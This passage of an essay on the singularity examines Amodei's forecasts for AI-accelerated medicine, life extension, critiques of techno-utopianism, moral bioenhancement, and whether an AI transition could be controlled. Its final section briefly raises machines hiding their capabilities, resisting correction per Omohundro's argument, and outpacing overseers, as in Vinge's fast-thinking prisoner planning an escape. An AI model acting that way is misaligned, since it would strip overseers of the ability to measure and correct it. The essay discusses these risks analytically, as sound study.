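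Poverty also has causes other than ignorance. United Nations agencies estimated that about 673 million people went hungry in 2024, although farmers grow enough food for everyone. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, and the last natural case was in 1977. For most of those 181 years, people knew how to prevent the disease but had not organised vaccination everywhere.

### How much can intelligence find out?

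The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known objection in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008. He wrote that processing power is not "a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". He also argued that being able to imagine a future, such as one with domed cities or commuting by jet pack, is no evidence that it will happen.

Amodei uses almost the same image, writing that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He and Pinker agree that thinking alone is not enough, so the disagreement is about how much it can achieve. Amodei borrows an idea from economics. If an air force has no spare planes, hiring more pilots hardly helps. In the same way, extra intelligence achieves little where something else is in short supply, and he lists what that might be:

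- **Time:** cells grow and animals age at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Data:** particle physicists have plenty of theories, but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Predictability:** even a very powerful AI could see only slightly further ahead in a chaotic system.
- **Human rules and habits:** trials need legal approval, and people may refuse a treatment that works.
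- **Physical laws:** some things are impossible for any mind.

Altman, by contrast, names only intelligence and energy as the fundamental limits on human progress. If Amodei's list is right, researchers would still have to wait for cells to grow even if both were abundant.

This waiting limits biology in the same way as long training runs limit AI research. Let w be the share of a project's time that goes to waiting which no amount of intelligence can shorten, and let k be how many times faster the remaining work becomes. Then

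speed-up of the project = 1/(w + (1 − w)/k)

A tenfold speed-up, which Amodei's forecast needs, is impossible unless waiting takes up less than a tenth of the time.

Amodei answers that laboratories can run many projects at once. Ten times as many projects produce ten times as many discoveries a year, even if each takes as long as before. But this works only for discoveries that do not depend on one another, and it requires ten times the laboratory space and ten times the staff, or robots to replace the staff. If each discovery depends on the previous one and takes at least a year, at most ten can be made in ten years. For this reason, Amodei is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year.

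He thinks most of the important discoveries don't depend on one another. He estimates that biology produces about one major new tool or technique a year, and that these account for more than half of its progress. He gives three reasons to believe that better thinking would produce more of them: the same few researchers often make several, many came from small projects that nobody had thought promising, and some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

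These reasons are weaker than they look. Researchers who have made one great discovery also get more money and better students, which helps them make another. Biologists did not simply overlook CRISPR for 25 years. In that time they found that its sequences came from viruses, showed in 2007 that it protects bacteria, and in 2011 identified an RNA molecule that the editing tool needs. A cleverer person in 1990 would still have needed to do those experiments, but would probably have done them sooner and in a better order.

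Amodei's individual forecasts can be checked against the reasons he gives for them. The calculations in the last column are not his.

| Forecast for the 5–10 years after powerful AI | Amodei's reason | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease | Past successes, and vaccines that scientists can quickly adapt | A vaccine still has to reach people |
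| At least 95% fewer cancer cases and deaths | Death rates already fall by about 2% a year | At that rate a 95% fall in deaths takes about 148 years, and a century brings 87% |
| Prevention of Alzheimer's | Better measurements should reveal its cause | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse, as he accepts |
| Cures for most mental illness | Progress in drugs, brain measurement, computation and therapy | Some conditions may come from the structure of the brain |
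| Lifespan doubled to 150 years | Life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century | Much of that gain came from saving children |
| Growth of 20% a year in poor countries, his "dream scenario" | East Asian economies managed about 10%, and new technology might add as much again | Sub-Saharan Africa would need about ten years to reach China's present income per person, even with no population growth |

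The lifespan forecast is the least secure, because life expectancy can rise without adults living any longer. If 40% of people die at the age of one and everybody else at 66, life expectancy is 40. Preventing all the child deaths raises it to 66. Amodei recognises that slowing ageing is a different task, but thinks human science would probably find a way to continue the rise in life expectancy.

Curing diseases one by one would not be enough to extend life radically. An adult's yearly risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so halving it at every age adds only about eight years of life. Extending life from 75 to 150 years this way would mean cutting the risk to about 1/660 of its present level. In 2024, S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues found that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990 in the longest-lived populations. They considered radical life extension implausible this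 century unless medicine can slow ageing itself.

Amodei cites some evidence that ageing can be slowed: drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, and turtles that live for 200 years. He thinks the most important missing tool may be a measure of biological age that a treatment can improve only by slowing ageing. Without one, researchers have to wait decades to find out whether people live longer. He admits that even if the forecast came true, people might not be able to confirm it within the ten years.

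### New drugs and old bodies

Drugs found with AI offer an early test of where the delays are. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. It reached a candidate drug in about 18 months, by early 2021. Results from a 71-patient trial appeared more than four years later, in June 2025. Over twelve weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. That is promising, but each group had fewer than 20 patients, and the trial mainly tested safety.

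Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the results of such drugs up to the end of 2023. Between 80% and 90% passed the first phase of trials, which mostly checks safety, compared with roughly half of drugs in general. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, about 40% succeeded, a rate similar to that of other drugs, though this figure is based on only ten drugs. If it holds up, AI has become good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, but is not yet much better than people at knowing which molecules will cure a disease.

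Amodei would reply that these systems were tools for one part of the work, while he means an AI that does everything a biologist does, including choosing experiments and directing laboratory staff. He also argues that trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect a benefit. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID in about nine months because they worked so well. If AI found drugs with equally large effects, trials would shrink. A treatment for ageing would gain less from this, since its main benefit takes decades to appear.

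Ageing research is at a much earlier stage. In January 2026 American regulators allowed Life Biosciences to begin the first human trial of partial reprogramming, which resets some of the chemical marks of age in cells. The patients have diseases of the optic nerve. Success would matter to them and encourage attempts in other tissues, but it would not show that anyone can rejuvenate a whole body.

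The record so far supports the claim that intelligence can find remedies faster, sometimes much faster at the design stage. But it doesn't follow that most disease will end within ten years or that the human lifespan will reach 150. Amodei's ten years begin only when an AI as capable as he describes exists, so the trials up to 2026 don't refute his prediction.

### Would people want it, and is speed the best way to get it?

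Few people object to curing cancer, but people disagree about extending life. Yudkowsky asks why "life is good, death is bad" should stop being true at a certain age. He argues that if anyone would pull a child off a railway track and cure a sick 45-year-old, it is also good to save a 95-year-old from old age.

The philosopher Bernard Williams replied to arguments of this kind in 1973, in an essay about an opera character who has lived for more than 300 years and is bored with everything. He argued that she eventually runs out of things worth wanting unless her character changes, and that if it changes enough to give her new desires, it is no longer clear that she is the one who survives. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky asks whether people would have to alter their minds to avoid boredom, for instance to enjoy carving table legs for a thousand years. He thinks some activities could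 stay enjoyable without such changes. Williams's argument is also weaker if people can end their longer lives when they choose than if they must live forever.

In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of Americans said they would not want treatments that let the average person live to at least 120, though 68% thought most other people would want them. Some may have imagined extra decades of frailty, so their answers could change if a treatment kept them healthy. Still, the survey gives reason to doubt that everyone shares the hope. Amodei's ideal of "biological freedom", in which people choose what to become, accommodates this disagreement better than a single plan for everyone would.

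People's approval also depends on what the greater minds do. Muehlhauser writes that an intelligence explosion would benefit humanity enormously if controlled, but could otherwise destroy everything people value. Zvi's *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* criticises Altman for suggesting that things will be fine, and argues that by default they will not be. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* starts from the same definition of powerful AI and discusses its dangers.

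About 150,000 people die each day, or about 55 million a year. If greater intelligence would prevent all these deaths, arriving a year earlier would save about 0.7% of the 8.2 billion people alive. Measured in lives, hurrying is therefore worth the risk only if it raises the chance of killing everyone by less than about 0.7 percentage points. This limit also depends on ethical choices. Counting future generations would lower it. Someone who cares only about people now alive could set it much higher, because without a cure for ageing they will all die anyway, and a cure might give each of them centuries more life.

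Yudkowsky later gave up the conclusion. When young, he reasoned that if true moral values exist, a superintelligence would probably discover them, so he saw little need to give it any. He has since rejected this reasoning and told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues against building superintelligence with anything like present methods.

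### Is this religion in technical dress?

People often joke that the singularity is "the rapture of the nerds". SelfAwarePatterns' *Is the singularity right around the corner?* (2019) applies the phrase to the hope that superhuman minds will upload people into virtual worlds, giving them immortality and a heaven on Earth. Several scholars have made the comparison seriously. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble traced Western enthusiasm for invention to medieval monks who saw the useful arts as a way to recover the perfection Adam had lost. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, found that writing about AI follows the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a corrupt world will soon give way to a perfect one where the saved receive new bodies.

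The philosopher John Gray writes in *The Immortalization Commission* (2011) that some of the Bolsheviks who had Lenin's body preserved hoped science would one day defeat death, and that one of them, Leonid Krasin, had taken this hope from Fedorov. Kurzweil has a similar wish. He has kept boxes of his dead father's papers and has built a chatbot that answers in words taken from his father's writings.

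Yudkowsky's account of how he came to the idea also resembles a conversion. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalls reading a sentence by Vinge about the point where extrapolation breaks down. He thought, "Yes, he's right", and then knew how he would spend the rest of his life. But when the journalist John Horgan asked him whether he was religious, in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he said no.

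The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a more political charge in 2024. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In their view, these movements overlap, descend partly from twentieth-century eugenics, and use the promise of utopia or the threat of extinction to justify expensive and harmful projects. They want developers to build testable systems for well-defined tasks instead of general machines that are supposed to do everything.

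The link to eugenics is real, since Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a prominent eugenicist. The acronym is a less useful guide to what people believe now. It groups people who want to build superintelligence quickly with people who want to stop it, and it includes effective altruists, who have also paid for many malaria nets. Amodei's forecast that parents will screen embryos for mental illness raises the old questions about eugenics again. He wants people to choose freely and accepts that such screening will be controversial, but if many parents choose to screen, people with disabilities could still become less welcome.

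Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and journalist, attacks what he calls the ideology of technological salvation in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that it reduces every problem to a technical one, is profitable for the people who preach it, and offers them an escape from ordinary limits, including death. Much of the book examines whether the ideology's promises are physically and biologically plausible.

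The standard reply to the charge that these hopes are religious is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe began in a very dense state, was a Catholic priest, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it seemed religious to him. Observations later supported Lemaître. Likewise, Fedorov's faith is not evidence about what medicine can do, and the resemblance of these hopes to the Book of Revelation does not show that ageing is incurable.

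The resemblance is still a reason to check the forecasts carefully, because people who badly want to avoid death may accept weak evidence that they will avoid it. Some critics suspect that forecasters place the singularity just within their own lifetimes, but Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found no clear sign of this when they examined dozens of AI predictions in 2012. A predicted date that keeps moving is a more serious warning sign. SelfAwarePatterns noted in 2019 that people were expecting the singularity in 20 to 30 years, although Vinge had said much the same in 1993. Kurzweil has kept his date of 2045, but his forecast for medical robots has slipped by about a decade.

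Only some versions of this hope can be tested. No evidence could count against a promise that greater intelligence will solve every problem at an unknown time and in ways nobody can understand. Amodei's forecasts about cancer and infectious disease could turn out wrong, provided that people can agree when his powerful AI has arrived. His essay also warns against treating technical goals in religious terms and expresses dislike for AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. But near the end he calls his own vision "a thing of transcendent beauty" and expects many people to be moved to tears when it comes true.

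## Could technology also mend human character and conflict?

Technology could perhaps mend some faults of character, since ordinary drugs already shift people's moral choices a little. It could also prevent conflicts that come from scarcity or mistaken beliefs. But if people understand each other perfectly and still want incompatible things, no invention can satisfy them all without changing what they want.

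| Imperfection | Example | Would more knowledge or power remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness of body | Cancer, blindness | Largely, if the hopes for medicine are right |
| Limits of intellect | Forgetting names, losing the thread of a long proof | Partly; a better mind has wider limits but still has some |
| Faults of character | Cruelty, envy, weakness of will | Not by itself; a cruel person with more power can do more harm |
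| Conflict | Two countries that claim the same city | Only where it comes from scarcity or error |

A smoker can know the risks, want to stop and still smoke, and greater intelligence may only help them find better excuses. Some writers therefore want to change human nature as well as people's circumstances.

Knowledge does more to prevent some conflicts. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1995 that war is costly, so both sides could usually gain by agreeing in advance to something like its expected result. Suppose two countries, A and B, dispute territory worth 100, and fighting would cost each of them 10. If both know that A would win 60% of the time, A expects a war to leave it with 50 and B expects 30. Any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 is then better for both. But if both are overconfident, A might expect to win 80% of the time and B 60%. A would then demand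 at least 70 and B at least 50, and no division of the territory could satisfy both.

Better forecasts would remove that disagreement, but not every reason for war. A country that expects its rival to become much stronger may attack now, because the rival can't credibly promise to keep today's bargain later. Fast technological change makes such shifts of power more likely. Countries may also fight over something that is hard to divide, such as a holy site.

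### The case for changing human nature

The British philosopher David Pearce wants to abolish suffering by changing the genes that make it possible. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce (1995) argues that animals evolved pain and discontent because these helped them spread their genes. People also get used to good fortune and drift back towards their usual mood, an effect known as the hedonic treadmill. Pearce concludes that no political or economic reform can make people happy for good. He proposes raising people's usual mood, first with drugs and later by editing genes.

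Pearce argues that people could survive permanent bliss without pain to warn them of danger, because their feelings would still rise and fall with events, though only between good and better. As a hint of what is possible, he cites patients at an American tuberculosis sanatorium in the early 1950s who became unusually cheerful on the drug iproniazid, an effect that did not wear off with use.

Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* connects Pearce's view with a crisis John Stuart Mill had as a young man, when he realised that he would not be happy even if all the reforms he wanted came about. But Mill recovered, partly by reading Wordsworth. The hedonic treadmill may also be weaker than Pearce suggests. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini found in 2020 that large Swedish lottery prizes raised winners' life satisfaction for more than a decade, though they affected happiness less.

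In 1995 Pearce expected suffering to disappear over the next thousand years or so. In an anniversary interview, *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Joy, 2025), he still expects suffering to last at least several more centuries, partly because unedited genes will persist unless all parents agree to edit their children's. He says that raising people's usual mood need not change their values or relationships, but admits that this is the "homely story" he tells conservative audiences. He also says that "archaic humans should be reprogrammed or retired", which would give people little freedom to decline.

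Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, makes the more modest argument that some posthuman lives would be very good and that most people could benefit from becoming posthuman. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity, whether for healthy life, thought or emotion, far beyond what any present human can reach without new technology. He deliberately leaves aside the cost, the risks and the effects on society.

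One of Bostrom's reasons is that the people best placed to judge a capacity usually want more of it. Gifted musicians work hard to become more musical, and most healthy 90-year-olds would like another healthy year. It would be odd if gains stopped being worth having exactly at the human maximum. Bostrom also compares humanity to a tribe that has never left its narrow valley. The land outside is so vast that it probably contains something valuable.

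Bostrom accepts that some posthuman lives would be wretched, and the number of possible lives doesn't help anyone find the good ones. His case is weakest for emotion, because people disagree about what would count as an improvement. Nearly everyone would consider curing suicidal depression an improvement, but not everyone would want to feel less anger at injustice.

### Has power outgrown the moral sense?

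The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that human moral feelings evolved in small groups with simple tools, where one person could harm only a few others. People therefore care most about the near future and about those close to them. *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* adds nepotism and xenophobia to the tendencies that suit the modern world badly. Persson and Savulescu want research into moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs, genetic changes and other biological means to make people more altruistic and fair.

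Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, base their argument on the claim that harming is easier than helping. They observe that most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but may never have a chance to save as many. A living thing survives only while many conditions are met at once, and removing any one of them is enough to kill it. Smallpox killed 300 million people in the twentieth century, and eradicating it took a ten-year worldwide campaign. Terrorists could start a new epidemic much faster by releasing the virus at major airports.

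A simple calculation supports their worry but also suggests how much the remedy would have to achieve. If n people are able to cause a catastrophe, and each independently has a yearly chance p of doing so, then

chance of at least one catastrophe in a year = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With a million such people, each with a one-in-ten-million chance per year, the combined chance is about 9.5% a year, or more than 99% over fifty years. Halving p for everyone lowers the fifty-year chance only to 92%. To reduce it to 5%, p would have to fall a hundredfold.

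The people most likely to misuse a weapon are unlikely to volunteer for moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu concluded in 2008 that it should be compulsory if anyone developed a safe and effective method. But a government that could alter everyone's motives might make people obedient rather than fair. Tighter control of dangerous materials would also reduce the risk, without altering anyone's motives.

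Their argument is more convincing for dangers that arise because many people each care slightly too little. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* names climate change and antibiotic resistance as threats that persist because people are too apathetic to change their behaviour. A modest change in most people would help with such threats, even if some refused it.

### The freedom to do wrong

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, the bioethicist John Harris (2010) objects that doing right would no longer be a virtue if a treatment made wrongdoing impossible. He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes people "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris prefers upbringing, education and better reasoning. Racism, for example, probably rests on false beliefs, and it has declined greatly in the past century without biological treatment. He also doubts that a drug could weaken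 only the bad aversions, because someone who felt less hostility to strangers might also feel less horror at torture.

Persson and Savulescu reply that moral enhancement would leave people free on either of the two main views of freedom. If people can be free even when causes fully determine what they do, someone who reliably does right is as free as any thoroughly decent person is now. If freedom instead requires that nothing fully determines a choice, no treatment can fully determine it either. Thomas Douglas, in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, adds that people who can resist temptation often fail to, which gives them a reason to want help.

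These replies work well as a defence of a treatment that makes someone kinder, but less well as a defence of the "God Machine", an imaginary computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents the most atrocious ones. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, accept that the machine would restrict freedom, but argue that people would keep a great deal of it and that protecting victims justifies the loss. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, questions whether anything can be a moral enhancement if it denies people the choice of trying to be good. The machine would protect victims, but, as *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* notes, preventing an action may leave the immoral motive unchanged.

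Another worry is that moral progress from a pill is worth less than progress through effort. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* (Gordon, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) concludes that this may be true of some speculative methods, but not of moral enhancement in general. People who are treated more kindly have little reason to mind how that came about.

### What the experiments have found

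No experiment has made anyone a better person in general, but several have changed particular choices. In 2015 Molly Crockett and colleagues offered volunteers money for accepting electric shocks, either for themselves or for a stranger. On a placebo, people gave up about 35 pence per shock to spare themselves and 44 pence to spare the stranger. On the antidepressant citalopram, they gave up about 60 and 73 pence. The drug made people more reluctant to harm either themselves or the stranger, but the ratio between the two amounts hardly changed, so they did not become less selfish.

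Results for oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, are less encouraging. A well-known experiment suggested that it makes people more trusting, but Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 with more than 600 men and found no overall effect. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported in 2011 that oxytocin made Dutch men favour their own group, a bias that Persson and Savulescu hope to reduce.

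In 2012 Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues tested propranolol, a heart drug, on 36 volunteers, half of whom took a placebo. Those on the drug showed less racial bias in a test of automatic associations, but their stated attitudes did not differ from the placebo group's. That fits Harris's view that drugs won't correct people's beliefs. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* likewise predicts that brain stimulation will alter some moral decisions but not others. Most of these experiments measured choices within hours of a single dose, so they are poor evidence of lasting changes in character.

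### Life as a gift, and the reversal test

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, objects to the wish for mastery behind such projects. In *The Case Against Perfection*, a 2004 essay he later expanded into a book, he argues that people should treat talents and children partly as gifts they did not choose and can't fully control. He accepts medicine that restores health. But he expects that if parents could design their children, people would lose their humility and parents would be blamed for every trait. He also expects that talented people would feel less obliged to share with others, because they would no longer see their talent as luck.

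Bostrom answers that his claim is only about whether the result of becoming posthuman could be good, not about what the wish to become posthuman expresses. He adds that a trait is not good merely because it is natural, since human nature contains much that is "thoroughly unrespectable".

In 2006, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the reversal test for examining objections of this kind. When someone thinks that increasing a trait would have bad consequences overall, the test is to ask whether decreasing it would be bad too. If they think it would, they must explain why the present level is about the best possible. Someone who can't may simply prefer whatever already exists.

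A critic might oppose a safe treatment that increased people's concern for strangers by a tenth, fearing that parents would then neglect their own children. Few critics would welcome a treatment that reduced it by a tenth, so they have to explain why people now have the right amount. There is a good explanation for some traits, such as body temperature, which is close to its best level because both fever and cold are dangerous. But concern for strangers evolved in small groups according to what spread people's genes, and it would be a coincidence if the same amount were also best for eight billion people with nuclear weapons.

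The critic may answer that the change itself is the danger. Bostrom and Ord add a second step to address this. Suppose a chemical in the water is about to reduce people's concern for strangers, and everyone takes a permanent treatment to keep it steady. Years later the chemical disappears. Because the treatment still works, concern will rise above its old level unless people take another drug to lower it. Someone who would not take that drug apparently thinks the higher level is acceptable, and was objecting only to the change.

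The test compares consequences, but Sandel objects partly to an attitude. A father who orders a kind son as he would order a car may have failed as a father, even if the son is happy. Sandel's fear that the talented will stop sharing, however, is a prediction about consequences, and greater concern for strangers would directly counteract that outcome.

### Goods that cannot multiply and values that clash

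The economist Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that growth can't give everyone what the rich have now. He described positional goods, whose supply is fixed or whose value depends on how one person's share compares with other people's. If a lake has room for 100 houses and 1,000 families want one, doubling every family's income only raises the price.

Enhancement could become a contest of the same kind. If employers hire the cleverest applicant, a pill that makes all applicants equally cleverer doesn't change who gets the job, yet anyone who refuses it is at a disadvantage. Bostrom would reply that cleverness also has value apart from rank, since people enjoy understanding more of a piece of music whether or not others understand it too. People could also invent more contests, though only one person can come first in each. They could simulate as many lakes as they liked,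 but a simulated lake won't satisfy a family that wants the original.

Conflict would remain even if people did not care about rank. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that genuine values can be incompatible, so no final solution could satisfy all of them. A judge who shows a thief mercy withholds the punishment he deserves, and giving the strong more freedom can make the weak less safe. In Berlin's view, knowledge cannot settle such choices, because people who know all the facts can still reasonably weigh the values differently.

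Many familiar trade-offs come from scarcity, so technology could ease them. A rich enough government would not have to choose between a hospital and a theatre, and groups with different values could live further apart. But parents and the state would still disagree about how to bring up a child, who has only one childhood. Pearce avoids the problem by ranking everything according to how much suffering it prevents, but few people share that ranking. He also thinks it would have been better if life had never evolved.

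Choosing how to improve people raises the same difficulty, because those who choose have the faults they are supposed to correct. Critics cited in *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* point out that people disagree about right and wrong, so they have no common standard of moral improvement. Pearce would make people happier, Persson and Savulescu would make them fairer, and Harris would make them better at reasoning, while a dictator would probably make them loyal.

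This circle does not rule out all improvement. Imperfect parents sometimes raise children who are better than they are, and smokers can recognise that they should stop. People agree on many faults, such as cruelty, even if they disagree about the ideal character, so they could begin with small, reversible changes. Yudkowsky has also proposed that a machine work out what people would want if they knew more.

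However, Bostrom's appeal to the best judges becomes unreliable here. A treatment that made people content with everything would also make them content with the treatment, so their later approval would not be evidence that they had chosen well.

### Who would live forever?

People's answers about whether they want a long life depend heavily on how the question is worded. Bostrom cites a survey in which only 27% of respondents wanted to live to 100 or beyond, but 64% said a strict diet, regular exercise and no alcohol would be worth it to reach that age. He suspects that people answer an abstract question with the attitude they think others approve of.

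In his argument about the bored opera character Elina Makropulos, Williams distinguishes desires people have on the assumption that they will live, such as the wish for food, from "categorical" desires that give them a reason to go on living, such as wanting to finish a book. Elina has exhausted her categorical desires. New ones would help only if the person living the endless life were still her and that life made sense in terms of the aims she has now.

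The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that some pleasures are repeatable. A person can enjoy a good meal or a piece of music and, after a suitable interval, look forward to it again. This makes boredom less certain, though such pleasures might not give someone a reason to live.

Vinge reached a similar dilemma by thinking about mental capacity. After a few thousand years, a mind that never grew would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person", but one that grew without end might feel little kinship with the person it had been.

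For a fixed mind to start looping so soon, it would have to run out of new kinds of experience or forget old ones to make room. It wouldn't run out of possible states that quickly, since even 300 bits of memory allow about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If it forgot old experiences, it might repeat itself without ever being bored.

Forgetting makes the other half of the dilemma worse. If a person loses a tenth of their remaining memories and projects every decade, they keep 12% of the originals after 200 years and less than 0.003% after a thousand. The bioethicist Walter Glannon concludes that living 200 years or more would be undesirable, because the person at the end would not be the same person who began that life.

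Bostrom objects that this would also make it bad for small children to grow up, since adults remember almost nothing of that age. He thinks a person could survive great changes if they were gradual and freely chosen, and if the person kept old memories, relationships and many basic desires. He agrees with Vinge that mental growth would have to continue. The comparison with childhood suggests that such growth can be good for someone. But adults don't carry out the plans they had at three, so the comparison is less comforting to a person who wants to live for a thousand years to complete a present project.

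Living longer might also improve character. In another essay, Bostrom imagines Beethoven and Goethe still alive, and admits that they might have become "rigid old grumps". But he thinks that if they had kept their youthful health, they might have continued to mature as people and as artists.

### Purpose in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would do if technology could meet every practical need and society were well governed. He treats the loss of paid work as the smaller problem, because people could still raise children, learn languages and keep fit. In his "solved world", these activities lose their practical point too. A machine could raise a child better than its parents, a drug could provide fitness without exercise, and people could remove their boredom directly.

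He looks for values that would survive. Pleasure, rich experience and activities that people do for their own sake would. People could also set themselves artificial goals, as mountaineers do when they climb a peak that a helicopter could reach. The most interesting cases are purposes that come from other people or from tradition. If someone promises a dying friend to tend a garden personally, no robot can keep that promise for them.

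In 2008 Bostrom answered that posthumans who found their challenges too easy could take on harder ones. *Deep Utopia* considers a world in which machines have already met those harder challenges. Artificial goals help, but people may find it hard to take a goal seriously if they could delete it at will. Promises and shared traditions are less vulnerable to this problem because giving them up would let somebody else down.

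Vinge doubted even the best outcome he could imagine. He had hoped that raising human intelligence through networks and brain interfaces, which he called intelligence amplification, would be safer than building separate machine minds. But one of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Vinge wrote that people evolved to see competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one based on "fang and talon". Persson and Savulescu consider human character unfit for the power people already have, and amplification would give people more.

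Bostrom (2005) writes in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* that transhumanists want enhancement to be widely available, with broad freedom for individuals to choose. Wide access would make a small elite less likely, but those who refused enhancement could still fall behind. Vinge hoped at most that they would be treated benignly. He recalled a rule that he attributed to Good but could not source: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He wrote that most of his friends did not believe in it because it is so hard to say what the stronger party gains by following it.

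If people could merge their minds, as Vinge expected, two rivals might end their conflict by becoming one person. Vinge thought this future would not fit ordinary ideas of good and evil, and that it resembled both his happiest dreams and his worst case. He thought much of what people value need never be lost, but his examples were knowledge, memory and thought, and he did not mention love or fairness, which both need more than one person.

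## Can a transition be controlled if its outcome cannot be foreseen?

People can control a transition whose outcome they cannot foresee, as long as they can notice what is going wrong and correct it before it grows too large. This takes much less foresight than predicting the outcome. But a fast enough singularity would leave no time for correction, so people could influence it only through decisions they had made beforehand.

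The same writers often call the singularity unforeseeable yet hope to guide it. Vinge describes "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", but in the abstract of the same paper he asks whether people can guide events so as to survive. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon recommend ways to make a "controlled intelligence explosion" more likely than an uncontrolled one. Bostrom pointed out the conflict in 1998. If people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they would have no reason to try to make it go well, because they could not expect any action to work out better than any other.

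The two positions are compatible if the ignorance is only partial. Someone who steers also needs different knowledge from someone who forecasts.

### What control requires

A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without forecasting the weather. It measures the temperature and switches the heating on when the room falls slightly below that setting. Engineers call this feedback, and it can work even on chaotic systems, whose distant future nobody can predict. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, repeated adjustments can hold such a system close to a regular motion. The controller needs a measurement of the system's current state and an estimate of which way a small push will move it, but it doesn't need a long-range forecast.

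| Condition | In a heated room | How a singularity could break it |
|---|---|---|
| A target | 20°C | People disagree about the aim, or its terms stop making sense, as "one person, one vote" would if minds could merge |
| A measurement | A thermometer | Machines hide what they can do, or people don't understand what they see |
| A known direction | Heating makes the room warmer | Nobody can tell whether a step makes the outcome better or worse |
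| Enough power | The heater replaces heat faster than the room loses it | People depend on the machines, or the machines resist |
| Enough speed | The heater responds in minutes, and the room cools over hours | Abilities multiply while people are still deciding |
| Room for error | An hour of cold does no lasting harm | One mistake may be final |

Acceleration by itself violates only the condition about speed. Greater-than-human minds threaten the conditions about measurement and power more than acceleration does, even if they arrive slowly. Unlike a room controlled by a thermostat, a machine that pursues a goal may have a reason to avoid correction, as Omohundro argued.

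A short calculation shows how speed matters. Suppose a problem doubles in size every D months. People first notice it at size 1 and can still correct it at any size up to M. Then

longest tolerable delay = D × log₂(M)

The delay includes the time to decide and the time to act. If M is 100, people have about 6.6 doublings. That is 46 months if the problem doubles every seven months, 27 months if it doubles every four, and less than a week if it doubles every day. Making the powers of correction ten times stronger, which raises M to 1,000, adds only 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at the four-month pace.

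Vinge's own, more extreme example is a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards. If the guards hesitate for one minute, the prisoner has almost two years to plan an escape.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why people so often correct a technology too late. While it is new, they could change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. Once they know, so much depends on it that "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

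USC Dornsife's *Erik van Der Vleuten talks about the unintended consequences of technology* uses the car as an example. In Henry Ford's time, people could still have influenced how the car developed. By the time they understood its effects on air and cities, they had built roads, suburbs and industries around it.

The same page mentions antibiotics, whose overuse has bred resistant bacteria. That case is a little different because Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned of resistance in his 1945 Nobel lecture. Doctors and farmers overused the drugs anyway, so early knowledge is not always enough. *Social Control of Technological Risks* therefore recommends examining what people know and what they can control separately. It lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest cases, a description that fits AI well.

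Acceleration shortens the time between learning about a harm and losing the ability to prevent it. Suppose a technology becomes hard to reverse after its use has doubled six times, and its harms take three years to show, perhaps because they affect children's development. If use doubles every two years, people have nine years to act once the harms show. If it doubles every year, they have three. If it doubles every four months, the technology becomes hard to reverse a year before the harms show.

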